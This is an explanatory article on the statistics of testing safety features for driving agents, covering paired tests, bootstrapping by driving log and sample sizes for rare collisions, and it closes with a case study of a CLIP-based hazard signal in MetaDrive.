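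The training seed should be separate from the seed that selects the test drives. In *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for recognising people's driving styles, one seed originally controlled both. Across three seeds, one model's measured gains in log-likelihood were 1.16, 0.05 and 0.67. When the researchers fixed the test drives and repeated the same three training runs, the gains were 0.07, 0.07 and 0.17, so most of the apparent training variation had come from the choice of test drives.

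Fixing the test drives made the training runs comparable, but a gain of 0.07 may be specific to those drives. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that the choice of test data caused much more variation than the network's random starting weights, and recommends several random splits over one fixed test set. A driving researcher can keep the runs comparable and rely less on one set of drives by drawing several sets of test scenarios in advance and running every trained agent on all of them.

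## How should matched results be analysed?

Shared scenarios make a comparison more precise only if the analysis uses the pairing. Suppose two agents each drive 1,000 shared scenarios once.

| | Agent with feature collides | Agent with feature doesn't collide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline collides | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Baseline doesn't collide | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

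The baseline collides in 6% of scenarios and the agent with the feature in 4%, a reduction of 2 percentage points. If the researcher treats the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error is

√((0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 1,000) = 0.97 points

and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points. A paired analysis instead gives each scenario a difference: 1 if only the baseline collided, −1 if only the agent with the feature did, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is still 2 points, but its standard error is

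√((0.04 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.63 points

and the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2. Without pairing, each agent would need about 2,400 runs for an interval that narrow.

When two driving agents are tested on the same scenes, their scores should be compared using the interval for the paired difference. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute. *PlanContext* (2026), which tests how 23 driving models respond to a changed navigation instruction, gives OneVL a score of 39.3 (interval 34.7 to 43.4) and ChainFlow-VLA 35.1 (31.2 to 38.8). Both models planned for the same recorded scenes, and the interval for their paired difference is 0.7 to 7.4, which excludes zero even though the separate intervals overlap.

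### McNemar's test

In 960 of the 1,000 scenarios, both agents had the same outcome, so those scenarios don't favour either agent. McNemar's test uses the other 40. If the feature made no difference, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10:

p = 2 × [C(40, 0) + C(40, 1) + … + C(40, 10)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002

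where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios from 40. An ordinary chi-square test, which assumes independent samples, gives about 0.04 for the same data. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing medical AI, recommends McNemar's test for comparing two programs on the same cases for this reason.

The exact test is conservative: when Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it in 9,595 situations with no real difference, it gave a false alarm only 2% of the time on average at the 5% threshold. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in those situations. Here it lowers p only from 0.0022 to 0.0015, but the choice matters more when few pairs differ. For a split of 7 to 1, the exact test gives 0.070 and the mid-p version gives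 0.039. The researcher should therefore choose the version before seeing the results.

Readers cannot run this test if a paper reports only the two collision rates. Totals of 60 and 40 collisions could come from a split of 20 to 0 (p = 0.000002), a split of 60 to 40 (p = 0.057), or anything in between.

### What counts as one observation?

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the simulator is perfectly repeatable and the 1,000 pairs come from running 100 scenarios ten times each, the split of 30 to 10 is really 3 to 1, and the correct p-value is 0.63 instead of 0.002.

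Repeats in CARLA aren't identical, so ten repeats of a scenario contain more information than one run, though usually less than ten different scenarios. If each scenario has m repeats and the paired differences within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the interval in the example widens to −0.9 to 4.9 points. The simplest remedy is to average the repeats within each scenario and analyse the 100 averages.

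Running new scenarios is usually a better use of computing time than repeating old ones. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows this for language models answering test questions. Extra answers to the same question reduce only the noise within that question, while extra questions also reduce the error caused by variation between questions. In one comparison, 1,000 questions with 256 answers each gave only a 21% chance of detecting the difference, and raising that to 80% would take 8,000 questions.

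The right unit also depends on the claim. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle permissions, limits its conclusions to the scenarios its researchers wrote by hand. Someone who only wants to know which agent does better on the 220 Bench2Drive routes can likewise treat the routes as fixed. A claim about similar routes elsewhere has to account for the choice of routes.

Scenes from one driving log, meaning one continuous recording, often share a road, the weather and some of the same cars. A method called the bootstrap can take this into account:

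1. Calculate the difference between the two agents in every scene.
2. Draw logs at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original test.
3. Keep all the scenes from each drawn log and average their differences.
4. Repeat the draw a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When the Score Becomes the Target* for seven pairs of driving models. Each pair was a model before and after optimisation, usually for a benchmark score. They also calculated intervals by drawing scenes individually, which ignores the logs they came from. The table shows some of the changes on NAVSIM, on a scale from 0 to 1.

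| Model and measure | Average change | Interval, drawing scenes | Interval, drawing logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B, overall score | +0.042 | 0.038 to 0.046 | 0.035 to 0.050 |
| ReCogDrive-2B, driving in the correct direction | −0.013 | −0.015 to −0.011 | −0.021 to −0.008 |
| NoRD, overall score | +0.108 | 0.101 to 0.114 | 0.096 to 0.120 |
| GTRS-Dense, overall score | +0.010 | 0.007 to 0.014 | 0.005 to 0.015 |

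For the overall score, drawing logs instead of scenes made the interval about 1.4 to 1.9 times as wide in six of the seven comparisons. These gains are large enough that the wider intervals still exclude zero, but a smaller gain's interval might not. *PlanContext* uses the same NAVSIM test but draws scenes. Its interval for OneVL's lead would include zero if it were a quarter wider, so that lead is less secure than it looks.

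A test can contain thousands of scenes from only a few recordings. *Language2Drive* (2026), which tests whether driving models follow spoken-style instructions, draws from only 19 recordings to compute its NAVSIM intervals. The recording is the right unit to draw, but intervals based on 19 of them are rough.

All test runs of one trained agent share the chance effects of its training, so the intervals in the table apply only to the models that Zhu and colleagues downloaded. With enough training runs, the bootstrap can include training variation by drawing training runs first and then test runs within each. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) resamples simulated societies in a similar way, drawing whole simulations and then individuals within each.

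Driving agents need a slightly different bootstrap procedure because they all share one list of scenarios. Each repetition should draw one set of scenarios and use it for every trained agent drawn, because giving each agent its own draw would make the interval too narrow. With only three training runs of each kind, the bootstrap is unreliable, and the small-sample interval from the *MOVER* example is a better choice.

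Resampling cannot account for the effect of a setting that was the same in every run. Zhu and colleagues tested the model Qwen-Drive before and after reinforcement learning, using two ways of turning its planned path into motion. Training raised the score by 0.136 with one and lowered it by 0.388 with the other. The intervals for both changes excluded zero, even when logs were resampled, so a researcher who tried only one way of producing motion could have been confident in a result that the other reversed.

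### How many scenarios do rare collisions need?

Small tests give imprecise estimates even for common outcomes. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, calculate that a success rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points with 10 runs and 10 points with 100. Near 90%, the margins are 19 and 6 points. Driving studies also use small tests; *RiskStage* (2026), for example, reports closed-loop averages over ten scenarios. An agent that has no collisions in ten runs could still have a true collision rate of 20%.

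To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, a paired test needs roughly

number of scenarios = 7.85 × d / g²

where d is the share of scenarios in which only one agent collides and g is the difference between the collision rates. In the opening example, d is 0.04 and g is 0.02, which gives 785 scenarios. The next table keeps the same pattern (the feature prevents half of the baseline's collisions and causes a third as many new ones) but makes collisions rarer.

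| Baseline's collision rate | Rate with feature | Shared scenarios needed | Separate scenarios needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 785 | 1,860 |
| 1% | 0.67% | 4,700 | 11,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.067% | 47,000 | 118,000 |

In every row, the agents' outcomes are expected to differ in about 31 shared scenarios. The chance of detecting a real difference between the agents depends on this number, not on the total number of scenarios. Similarly, *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) found in a related problem that, with the number of rare events held fixed, adding ordinary observations did not make its tests more likely to detect a real relationship.

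Small gains also take many scenarios to detect. If the agents still differ in 4% of scenarios but the feature lowers the collision rate only from 6% to 5.5%, the test needs about 12,600 scenarios.

All these figures assume independent scenarios, and the value of d, the share of scenarios in which the two programs disagree, is usually a guess. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends 57 matched pairs to detect a 20-point difference, but it assumes a d of 30% because the literature doesn't report disagreement rates. A driving researcher can estimate d from a pilot test, then use fresh scenarios for the main test.

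The researcher should also decide in advance when to stop running trials. Checking an ordinary test five times as the results come in, and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05, raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests account for repeated checking. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that its sequential test needed up to 70% fewer robot trials than a standard fixed-size test.

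*When is Enough Enough?* (2026) points out that simulations can produce so many runs that even very small differences pass traditional significance tests. With a million independent scenarios, a fall in the collision rate from 6% to 5.95% could be statistically significant, though few people would consider it important. The size of the gain therefore matters as well as the p-value.

### Can near misses stand in for collisions?

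Near misses are more common than collisions, so they need fewer scenarios. Many near-miss measures use the time to collision, which for one car following another is

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car 10 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of one second. *AgentDrive* (2026) sets its threshold at one second for a near miss and half a second for an unsafe event. If the baseline has near misses in 20% of scenarios and the feature reduces them in the pattern above, about 240 shared scenarios are enough, compared with 47,000 for collisions at a rate of 0.1%.

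That saving is only useful if the feature reduces collisions along with near misses. It might not, partly because time to collision applies only when the gap is closing. A car travelling 5 metres behind another at the same motorway speed doesn't count as a near miss, although it would probably crash if the car ahead braked hard.

*Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) checks a different warning measure by copying a simulation at a chosen moment, making the car ahead brake in the copy, and recording the smallest gap and any contact. In a pilot test, the following cars used the default settings of the Intelligent Driver Model and never hit the car ahead, because those settings produce very large gaps. That left no collisions to check the measure against, so the main test used drivers ranging from timid to aggressive.

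Training can also make near misses a poor predictor of collisions. Suppose a feature penalises the agent whenever its time to collision falls below one second. The agent may learn to stay at 1.1 seconds, which removes the near misses but perhaps few of the collisions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* warns against judging a program by a quantity it was trained to improve. A researcher who uses near misses should choose a near-miss measure that was not used in training, and check on difficult scenarios that agents with fewer near misses also have fewer collisions. Even then, it is safer to describe the result as a reduction in near misses.

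### Many metrics and scenario types

If a useless feature is tested on 20 independent metrics, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference at the 5% level. Splitting the results by scenario type creates the same problem.

Two common corrections for multiple testing start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the sorted p-values with 0.05 × 1/5, 0.05 × 2/5, and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. It limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted.

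| Scenario type | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| Pedestrian | 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Junction | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.03 |
| Roadworks | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Overtaking | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, four results are significant. Holm's method keeps two and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all four. Holm's method is better if each result will support a separate safety claim, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for effects to retest. *PlanContext* uses Benjamini–Hochberg for all 253 pairs of its 23 models and finds 193 significant differences. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) uses Holm's method for driving models tested in different combinations of scenery, season, weather, time of day and other road users.

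The correction for multiple tests has to include every test the researcher ran, because correcting only for the reported results would let through too many false positives. Zhu and colleagues corrected for groups of 24 to 42 tests and kept the groups unchanged when they left some results out of their main tables.

Choosing one main outcome in advance avoids most of this difficulty. For a collision penalty, the main outcome might be the share of all assigned scenarios that end in a collision. That outcome gets a single test at the 5% level, and the others are secondary. In *ERRAND*, a study of how AI agents keep their stored knowledge up to date, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) registered a main and a secondary outcome before the full experiments and reported both.

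Secondary outcomes are still needed to catch harm that the main outcome misses. For example, NAVSIM's original score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of paths that differed mainly in whether the car drove on the wrong side. The wrong-way cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, but the average score was practically the same for both sets of paths. For a feature meant to prevent collisions, the secondary outcomes should at least include route completion and rear-end collisions.

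### What if the interval includes zero?

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Suppose the researcher had run only 100 scenarios, and that only the baseline collided in three of them and only the agent with the feature collided in one. The estimated reduction would still be 2 points, but the interval would run from about −1.9 to 5.9. If the baseline's collision rate is 6%, the feature might prevent nearly all collisions or increase them by about a third. *TriDrive* (2026), a paper on forecasting human drivers' actions, calls such results inconclusive and says they don't establish that two methods are equivalent.

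To show that a feature does no important harm, the researcher has to decide beforehand how much harm would matter, then check that the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of that limit. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does this for robots that share less information to save bandwidth. It accepts a method if the lower end of the interval for the change in success rate is no worse than −5 points. That margin might suit a team of robots, but it would allow a driving agent's collision rate to rise from 6% to nearly 11%.

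A similar mistake is to conclude that a feature works for cut-ins but not at junctions because only the cut-in result is significant. Suppose the reductions, measured in separate sets of scenarios, are 3 points (0.5 to 5.5) for cut-ins and 2 points (−0.5 to 4.5) at junctions. The difference between them is 1 point, with an interval from −2.5 to 4.5, so the data don't show that the feature works better in one situation than in the other.

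A significance test and an interval can disagree because they measure different things. Zhu and colleagues compared how far cars strayed from their planned paths before and after NoRD's extra training. A signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to lean one way, gave a p-value below 0.0001, but the interval for the average change included zero, possibly because a few large changes offset many small ones. Zhu and colleagues relied on the intervals to judge average changes, which is sensible for a claim about average safety.

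### What should a report state?

Missing records can make a good analysis impossible. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compares about 9,000 baseline simulations with about 50 for each of 200 kinds of perception error, but it did not save the seed of each run. Nobody can now rerun a particular simulation with the same random draws. A report on a trained safety feature should give:

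- the main outcome, its exact definition and when the researcher chose it, along with all the other outcomes tested
- the scenarios, seeds, simulator version and settings for each agent, including any differences
- the number of runs planned, completed, repeated and excluded for each agent, with reasons
- the four counts from the paired table, or the difference in score for each scenario
- the size of the gain with its interval, and whether the analysis treated runs, scenarios, logs or training runs as the independent units
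- the number of training runs of each kind and the result of each one
- the number of statistical tests and the correction used
- the distance driven and the share of routes completed, alongside the collisions
- a link to the results of the individual runs

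## What did a controlled test of one trained safety feature find?

Tetteh and Fleming's September 2026 study tested a hazard signal from an image model as a safety feature in MetaDrive. They published results for every training run, so readers can check the study's main claim in detail. Compared with the baseline, the agent with the feature had far fewer episodes with a very high safety cost on the hardest of three levels, but more than twice as many on the easiest.

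### How the feature works

Both agents learn with PPO-Lagrangian, a reinforcement-learning method designed to maximise reward while keeping average cost within a limit. The agent earns reward for driving and incurs cost for unsafe events such as collisions. Here the limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. A penalty weight, λ, sets how heavily cost counts against the agent during training. It tends to rise when the average cost is above 25 and fall when it is below.

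The cost arrives only when a collision occurs, so the agent gets no direct warning of one. The feature is meant to supply that warning with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP is frozen, so training the driving agent doesn't change it. Every fourth step, the program draws the road from above, and CLIP compares the picture with four descriptions of safe driving and four of danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Averaging the matches within each group gives a safe score and a danger score, both between 0 and 1.

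The safe score changes the reward, and the danger score changes the penalty weight:

training reward = driving reward + 0.1 × κ × safe score

λ moves according to (average cost − 25) + 0.01 × (average danger score − 0.5)

Here κ is a "confidence gate" between 0 and 1 that shrinks the bonus when the two scores are nearly equal. The agent's input is a list of 259 numbers, not the pictures, and it doesn't need CLIP after training.

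The danger score had almost no effect. In FormulaOne, a racing simulation that Tetteh and Fleming used for diagnosis, it averaged about 0.62, so it added about 0.001 to a quantity whose magnitude was typically about 15. When they replayed the recorded updates from 189 training runs, removing the danger score never changed λ by more than 0.0004. A larger weight would not have provided a warning either, because the method averages the danger score over thousands of steps, which discards the timing. The main difference between the two agents is therefore the reward bonus.

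### Results on the three levels

Tetteh and Fleming trained each agent with 3 seeds on Easy, 5 on Medium and 10 on Hard. Every trained agent then drove 50 test episodes on the same numbered scenarios, with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each episode.

The main outcome is the share of episodes that end in "catastrophe", defined as a total cost above 100, four times the budget. An episode continues after a crash or after the car leaves the road, so cost can keep building up, and a catastrophe isn't necessarily a severe crash.

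| Level | Baseline | Agent with feature | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Training seeds with fewer catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 | 5.3 to 35.3 | 0 of 3 |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 | −8.8 to 14.0 | 3 of 5 |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 | −21.8 to −3.2 | 9 of 10 |

On Hard, the feature cut catastrophes by 39%, with an interval that excludes zero and an improvement in nine of ten training seeds. On Easy, it more than doubled them. A paper that covered only one of the two could have reported its result accurately and still missed that the effect reverses on the other.

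Matching the two agents' conditions rules out several explanations for the gap on Hard. The baseline didn't face denser traffic or a different list of scenarios, and no earlier episode could affect a later one through the simulator. Both agents also trained for a million steps.

Chance variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Tetteh and Fleming's intervals come from resampling training runs, which is unreliable with only three runs. On Easy, the small-sample interval for the three paired differences extends from −23 to +60 points, so the harm there is a serious warning but far from established.

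On Hard, sharing training seeds between the two agents did not make the comparison more precise. With seed 456, the baseline had catastrophes in 60% of episodes and the agent with the feature in 18%. With seed 789, the rates were 14% and 40%. Across the ten seeds, the correlation between the two agents' rates is −0.29, which is compatible with no relationship. The interval for the difference in rates is −25.1 to +0.7 points if the runs are paired by seed, and −22.9 to −1.5 if they are treated as independent. Only the first includes zero, so the result is near the edge of what ten runs can detect.

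### What happened when they trained the agent again?

Tetteh and Fleming also trained a second set of agents to test a different setting of the confidence gate. The new setting never took effect in MetaDrive, so the second set was an independent repeat of the original configuration. They use it only to measure how much the results vary.

| Level | Baseline | Feature, first set | Feature, second set | Feature, both sets |
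|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% | 28.0% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% | 24.6% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% | 22.1% |

The two sets differ by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points, although nothing about the feature changed. Such differences are to be expected. On Hard, the standard deviation between training runs is 13.1 points, so averages of ten and five runs should typically differ by about

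13.1 × √(1/10 + 1/5) ≈ 7 points

With only the second set, the gain would have been 4 points instead of 12 on Hard, and nearly 5 points on Medium.

The two sets share four training seeds on Hard. On those seeds, the published figures imply catastrophe rates of 30.5% for the baseline, 23.0% for the first set and 34.5% for the second. A researcher with only those four seeds could have concluded that the feature helps or that it harms, depending on which set they had trained.

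Pooling all 15 feature runs on Hard gives a reduction of 9.5 points, with an interval from roughly −21 to +2. That weakens the claim, but another experiment supports it. Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with two alternative sets of descriptions, using ten seeds per set on Hard. Those agents had catastrophe rates of 22.2% and 20.4%, so all four groups with the feature did better than the baseline, which had a rate of 31.6%. On Easy, all four did worse than the baseline.

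The difference on Hard therefore seems likely to be real, though probably somewhat smaller than the headline figure. The baseline is now the weakest part of the evidence, because every comparison on Hard uses the same ten baseline runs. If those runs were unrepresentative by chance, all the comparisons share the error. Training more baseline agents would be the most useful next step.

### Did the agent drive more safely or just drive less?

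On Hard, 28.6% of the feature agent's episodes had no cost and a return (total reward, without the bonus) below 20, compared with 5.2% of the baseline's. The car probably did very little in these episodes, so it had little exposure to hazards.

Tetteh and Fleming found that these episodes were concentrated in two training runs. Those runs can't account for all of the passive episodes, because there were 143 (28.6% of 500) and two runs contain only 100. Even if the agent had been passive in every episode of those two runs, it would also have been passive in 43 of the other 400, or 11%, which is still about twice the baseline's rate.

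Leaving out the passive episodes would give catastrophe rates of 33.3% for the baseline and 27.2% for the agent with the feature, a gap about half the size of the original. This is only a rough indication of how much passivity might matter, because it selects episodes by how each agent drove, and the passive episodes may have been unusually easy or hard.

Average return on Hard improved from −653 to −468 with the feature. Across all 36 training runs, however, return and cost have a correlation of −0.995, so return is almost another measure of cost. The share of each route completed would better show whether the agent with the feature made more progress.

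*OnCue* (2026), which trains driving agents on generated dangerous scenes, includes a more direct check. It adds a control agent with ordinary training that drives more slowly, because slowing down alone reduces collisions. It also repeats the tests with other road users on fixed timetables, so that none of them waits for a slow agent to arrive. Most of the reduction in collisions remained under the fixed timetables. The MetaDrive experiment would also benefit from a slowed baseline.

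### Did the image model see collisions coming?

Tetteh and Fleming tested for advance warning of collisions in FormulaOne, where a car has to follow a walled track. For each moment without contact, they checked whether a collision followed within 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps (40 steps is 1.6 seconds). They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a signal is higher at a random moment before a collision than at a random moment with no collision in the same number of steps. A useless signal has an AUC of 0.5.

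They calculated 96 AUCs, covering four signals, six time spans and two agents, with and without an adjustment for differences between episodes. All fell between 0.149 and 0.497, so no signal rose before collisions. Even the number of steps since the episode began had higher AUCs, from 0.512 to 0.614.

This is strong evidence that the danger score doesn't give advance warning. The evidence is less conclusive for the safe score, which should fall before a collision and did. When a lower safe score is treated as the warning, its adjusted AUCs range from 0.54 to 0.68. But the danger score fell by a similar amount, so the pictures may simply have matched every description less well when the car was near a wall. Tetteh and Fleming didn't measure advance warning in MetaDrive, where the gain appeared.

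The bonus might have affected what the agent on Hard learned without warning it of danger. In FormulaOne, the danger score hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 1% of its average. If the safe score is equally steady in MetaDrive, the bonus is nearly constant at 0.06 per step, because the confidence gate was almost fully open in the Hard frames that Tetteh and Fleming sampled. An agent could then collect nearly 60 points by standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps. This conjecture would fit both the passive episodes and the small effect of rewording the descriptions. A control that gives a constant bonus of 0.06 per step, without an image model, would test it.

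The experiment can't separate the bonus from the gate either, because the MetaDrive baseline has neither. In FormulaOne, removing only the gate raised the average training cost from 30.5 to 40.2, but lowered it for one of the three seeds.

### Is the feature better suited to dense traffic?

The difference in catastrophes goes from +18.7 points on Easy to +2.0 on Medium and −12.2 on Hard. This trend doesn't establish that the feature helps in dense traffic, because the map also changes between levels. Traffic density rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.35, while the map grows from three road blocks to five and then seven. Driving at all three densities on the same map would separate their effects.

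The gain on Hard also doesn't appear in the training records. At the end of training, the average cost per episode was 40.9 for the baseline and 43.8 for the agent with the feature. Training used random traffic and partly random actions, while the test used fixed traffic and non-random actions, so the results can differ. Still, the benefit may depend on how the agents were tested. Both agents' average costs exceeded the budget of 25 in training and in the test.

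Because the MetaDrive test scenarios came from the training pool, the results can't show whether the gain carries over to unfamiliar roads. In Bullet Safety-Gym, the study's other test of the feature, the catastrophe rates were almost equal, at 13.2% for the baseline and 12.7% for the agent with the feature.

### The same feature three months earlier

In June, Tetteh and Fleming's *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) had reported a different pattern for the same feature. Catastrophes fell from 41% to 26% on Medium, with an interval for the change of −26 to −5 points, but hardly changed on Hard (33% and 31%). Tetteh and Fleming concluded that the feature gave advance warning. They argued that merging traffic on Medium gave CLIP several steps' notice, while on Hard the penalty weight had settled at poor values in some runs.

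By September, the gain on Medium had disappeared and a gain had appeared on Hard. The June tests used 20 episodes per trained agent instead of 50, with random traffic and a simulator that carried over some of its state between episodes. The trained agents also differed, so nobody can say which change mattered most. But the pattern that the June explanation was meant to explain didn't repeat, which is a good reason to distrust explanations devised after seeing the results.

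The June paper also describes an attempt to fix an overlap between test and training scenarios. Tetteh and Fleming enlarged the pool from 100 scenarios to 10,000, but the test still used scenarios 0 to 19. Each scenario was selected by the remainder when its test number was divided by the pool size, and because the test numbers started at 10,000, the remainders were the same for both pools.

A third problem was that the outcome measure included a reward only one agent could earn. In June, the agent with the feature appeared to be the only one in FormulaOne that combined a substantial return with a cost within the budget. Its average training return was 31.8, but that included the bonus from CLIP. In the September evaluation without the bonus, its return was 0.06. In a separate test of six training methods, none of the 1,000 episodes completed the first of the track's seven stages.

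The FormulaOne results also show that the choice of baseline can reverse the feature's apparent effect. The agent with the feature had catastrophes in 8.0% of episodes. One baseline, trained with fewer updates per round and a different starting penalty weight, had them in 18.3%, so the feature would seem to cut the catastrophe rate by 56%. A baseline with matching settings had them in only 2.5%. Tetteh and Fleming rightly draw no safety conclusion from either comparison, because the matched baseline had only two training runs and lower cost on this track mostly meant that the agent moved less.

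### A second matched study

*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested a feature with a similar aim. A small network learns from the agent's own driving to predict how many steps remain before the next collision or departure from the road, up to 60 steps ahead. Unlike CLIP's scores, this prediction is learned from the events it predicts, and the agent can use it while driving because it is part of the agent's observation.

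They added the feature to five learning methods and trained each version with four seeds. They tested the versions with and without the feature on the same 1,000 scenarios, which were not used in training. The scenarios were rebuilt from real Waymo and nuPlan recordings in MetaDrive, with reactive traffic. The table shows the average cost per scenario, without and then with the feature.

| Learning method | Waymo | nuPlan |
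|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

Cost fell in seven of the ten comparisons but more than doubled in two. With PPO-Lagrangian, the method that Tetteh and Fleming used, it fell on both sets of recordings. However, that agent reached its destination more often on Waymo's recordings (90% of scenarios, up from 81%) and less often on nuPlan's (66%, down from 72%). As in the CLIP study, testing on only one set could have led to a much simpler conclusion.

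The held-out scenarios are a clear advantage over Tetteh and Fleming's design, but the statistics are weaker. Keswani and Bhattacharyya treat the 1,000 scenarios as the independent units, so their significance tests don't account for variation between training runs. They also report an effect size of 0.85 for the rise from 81% to 90%, on a scale where 0.5 counts as large. With 1,000 scenarios, their formula gives at most about 0.30 for a 9-point rise. The larger figure would make sense if they had counted only the scenarios in which the two agents' results differed.
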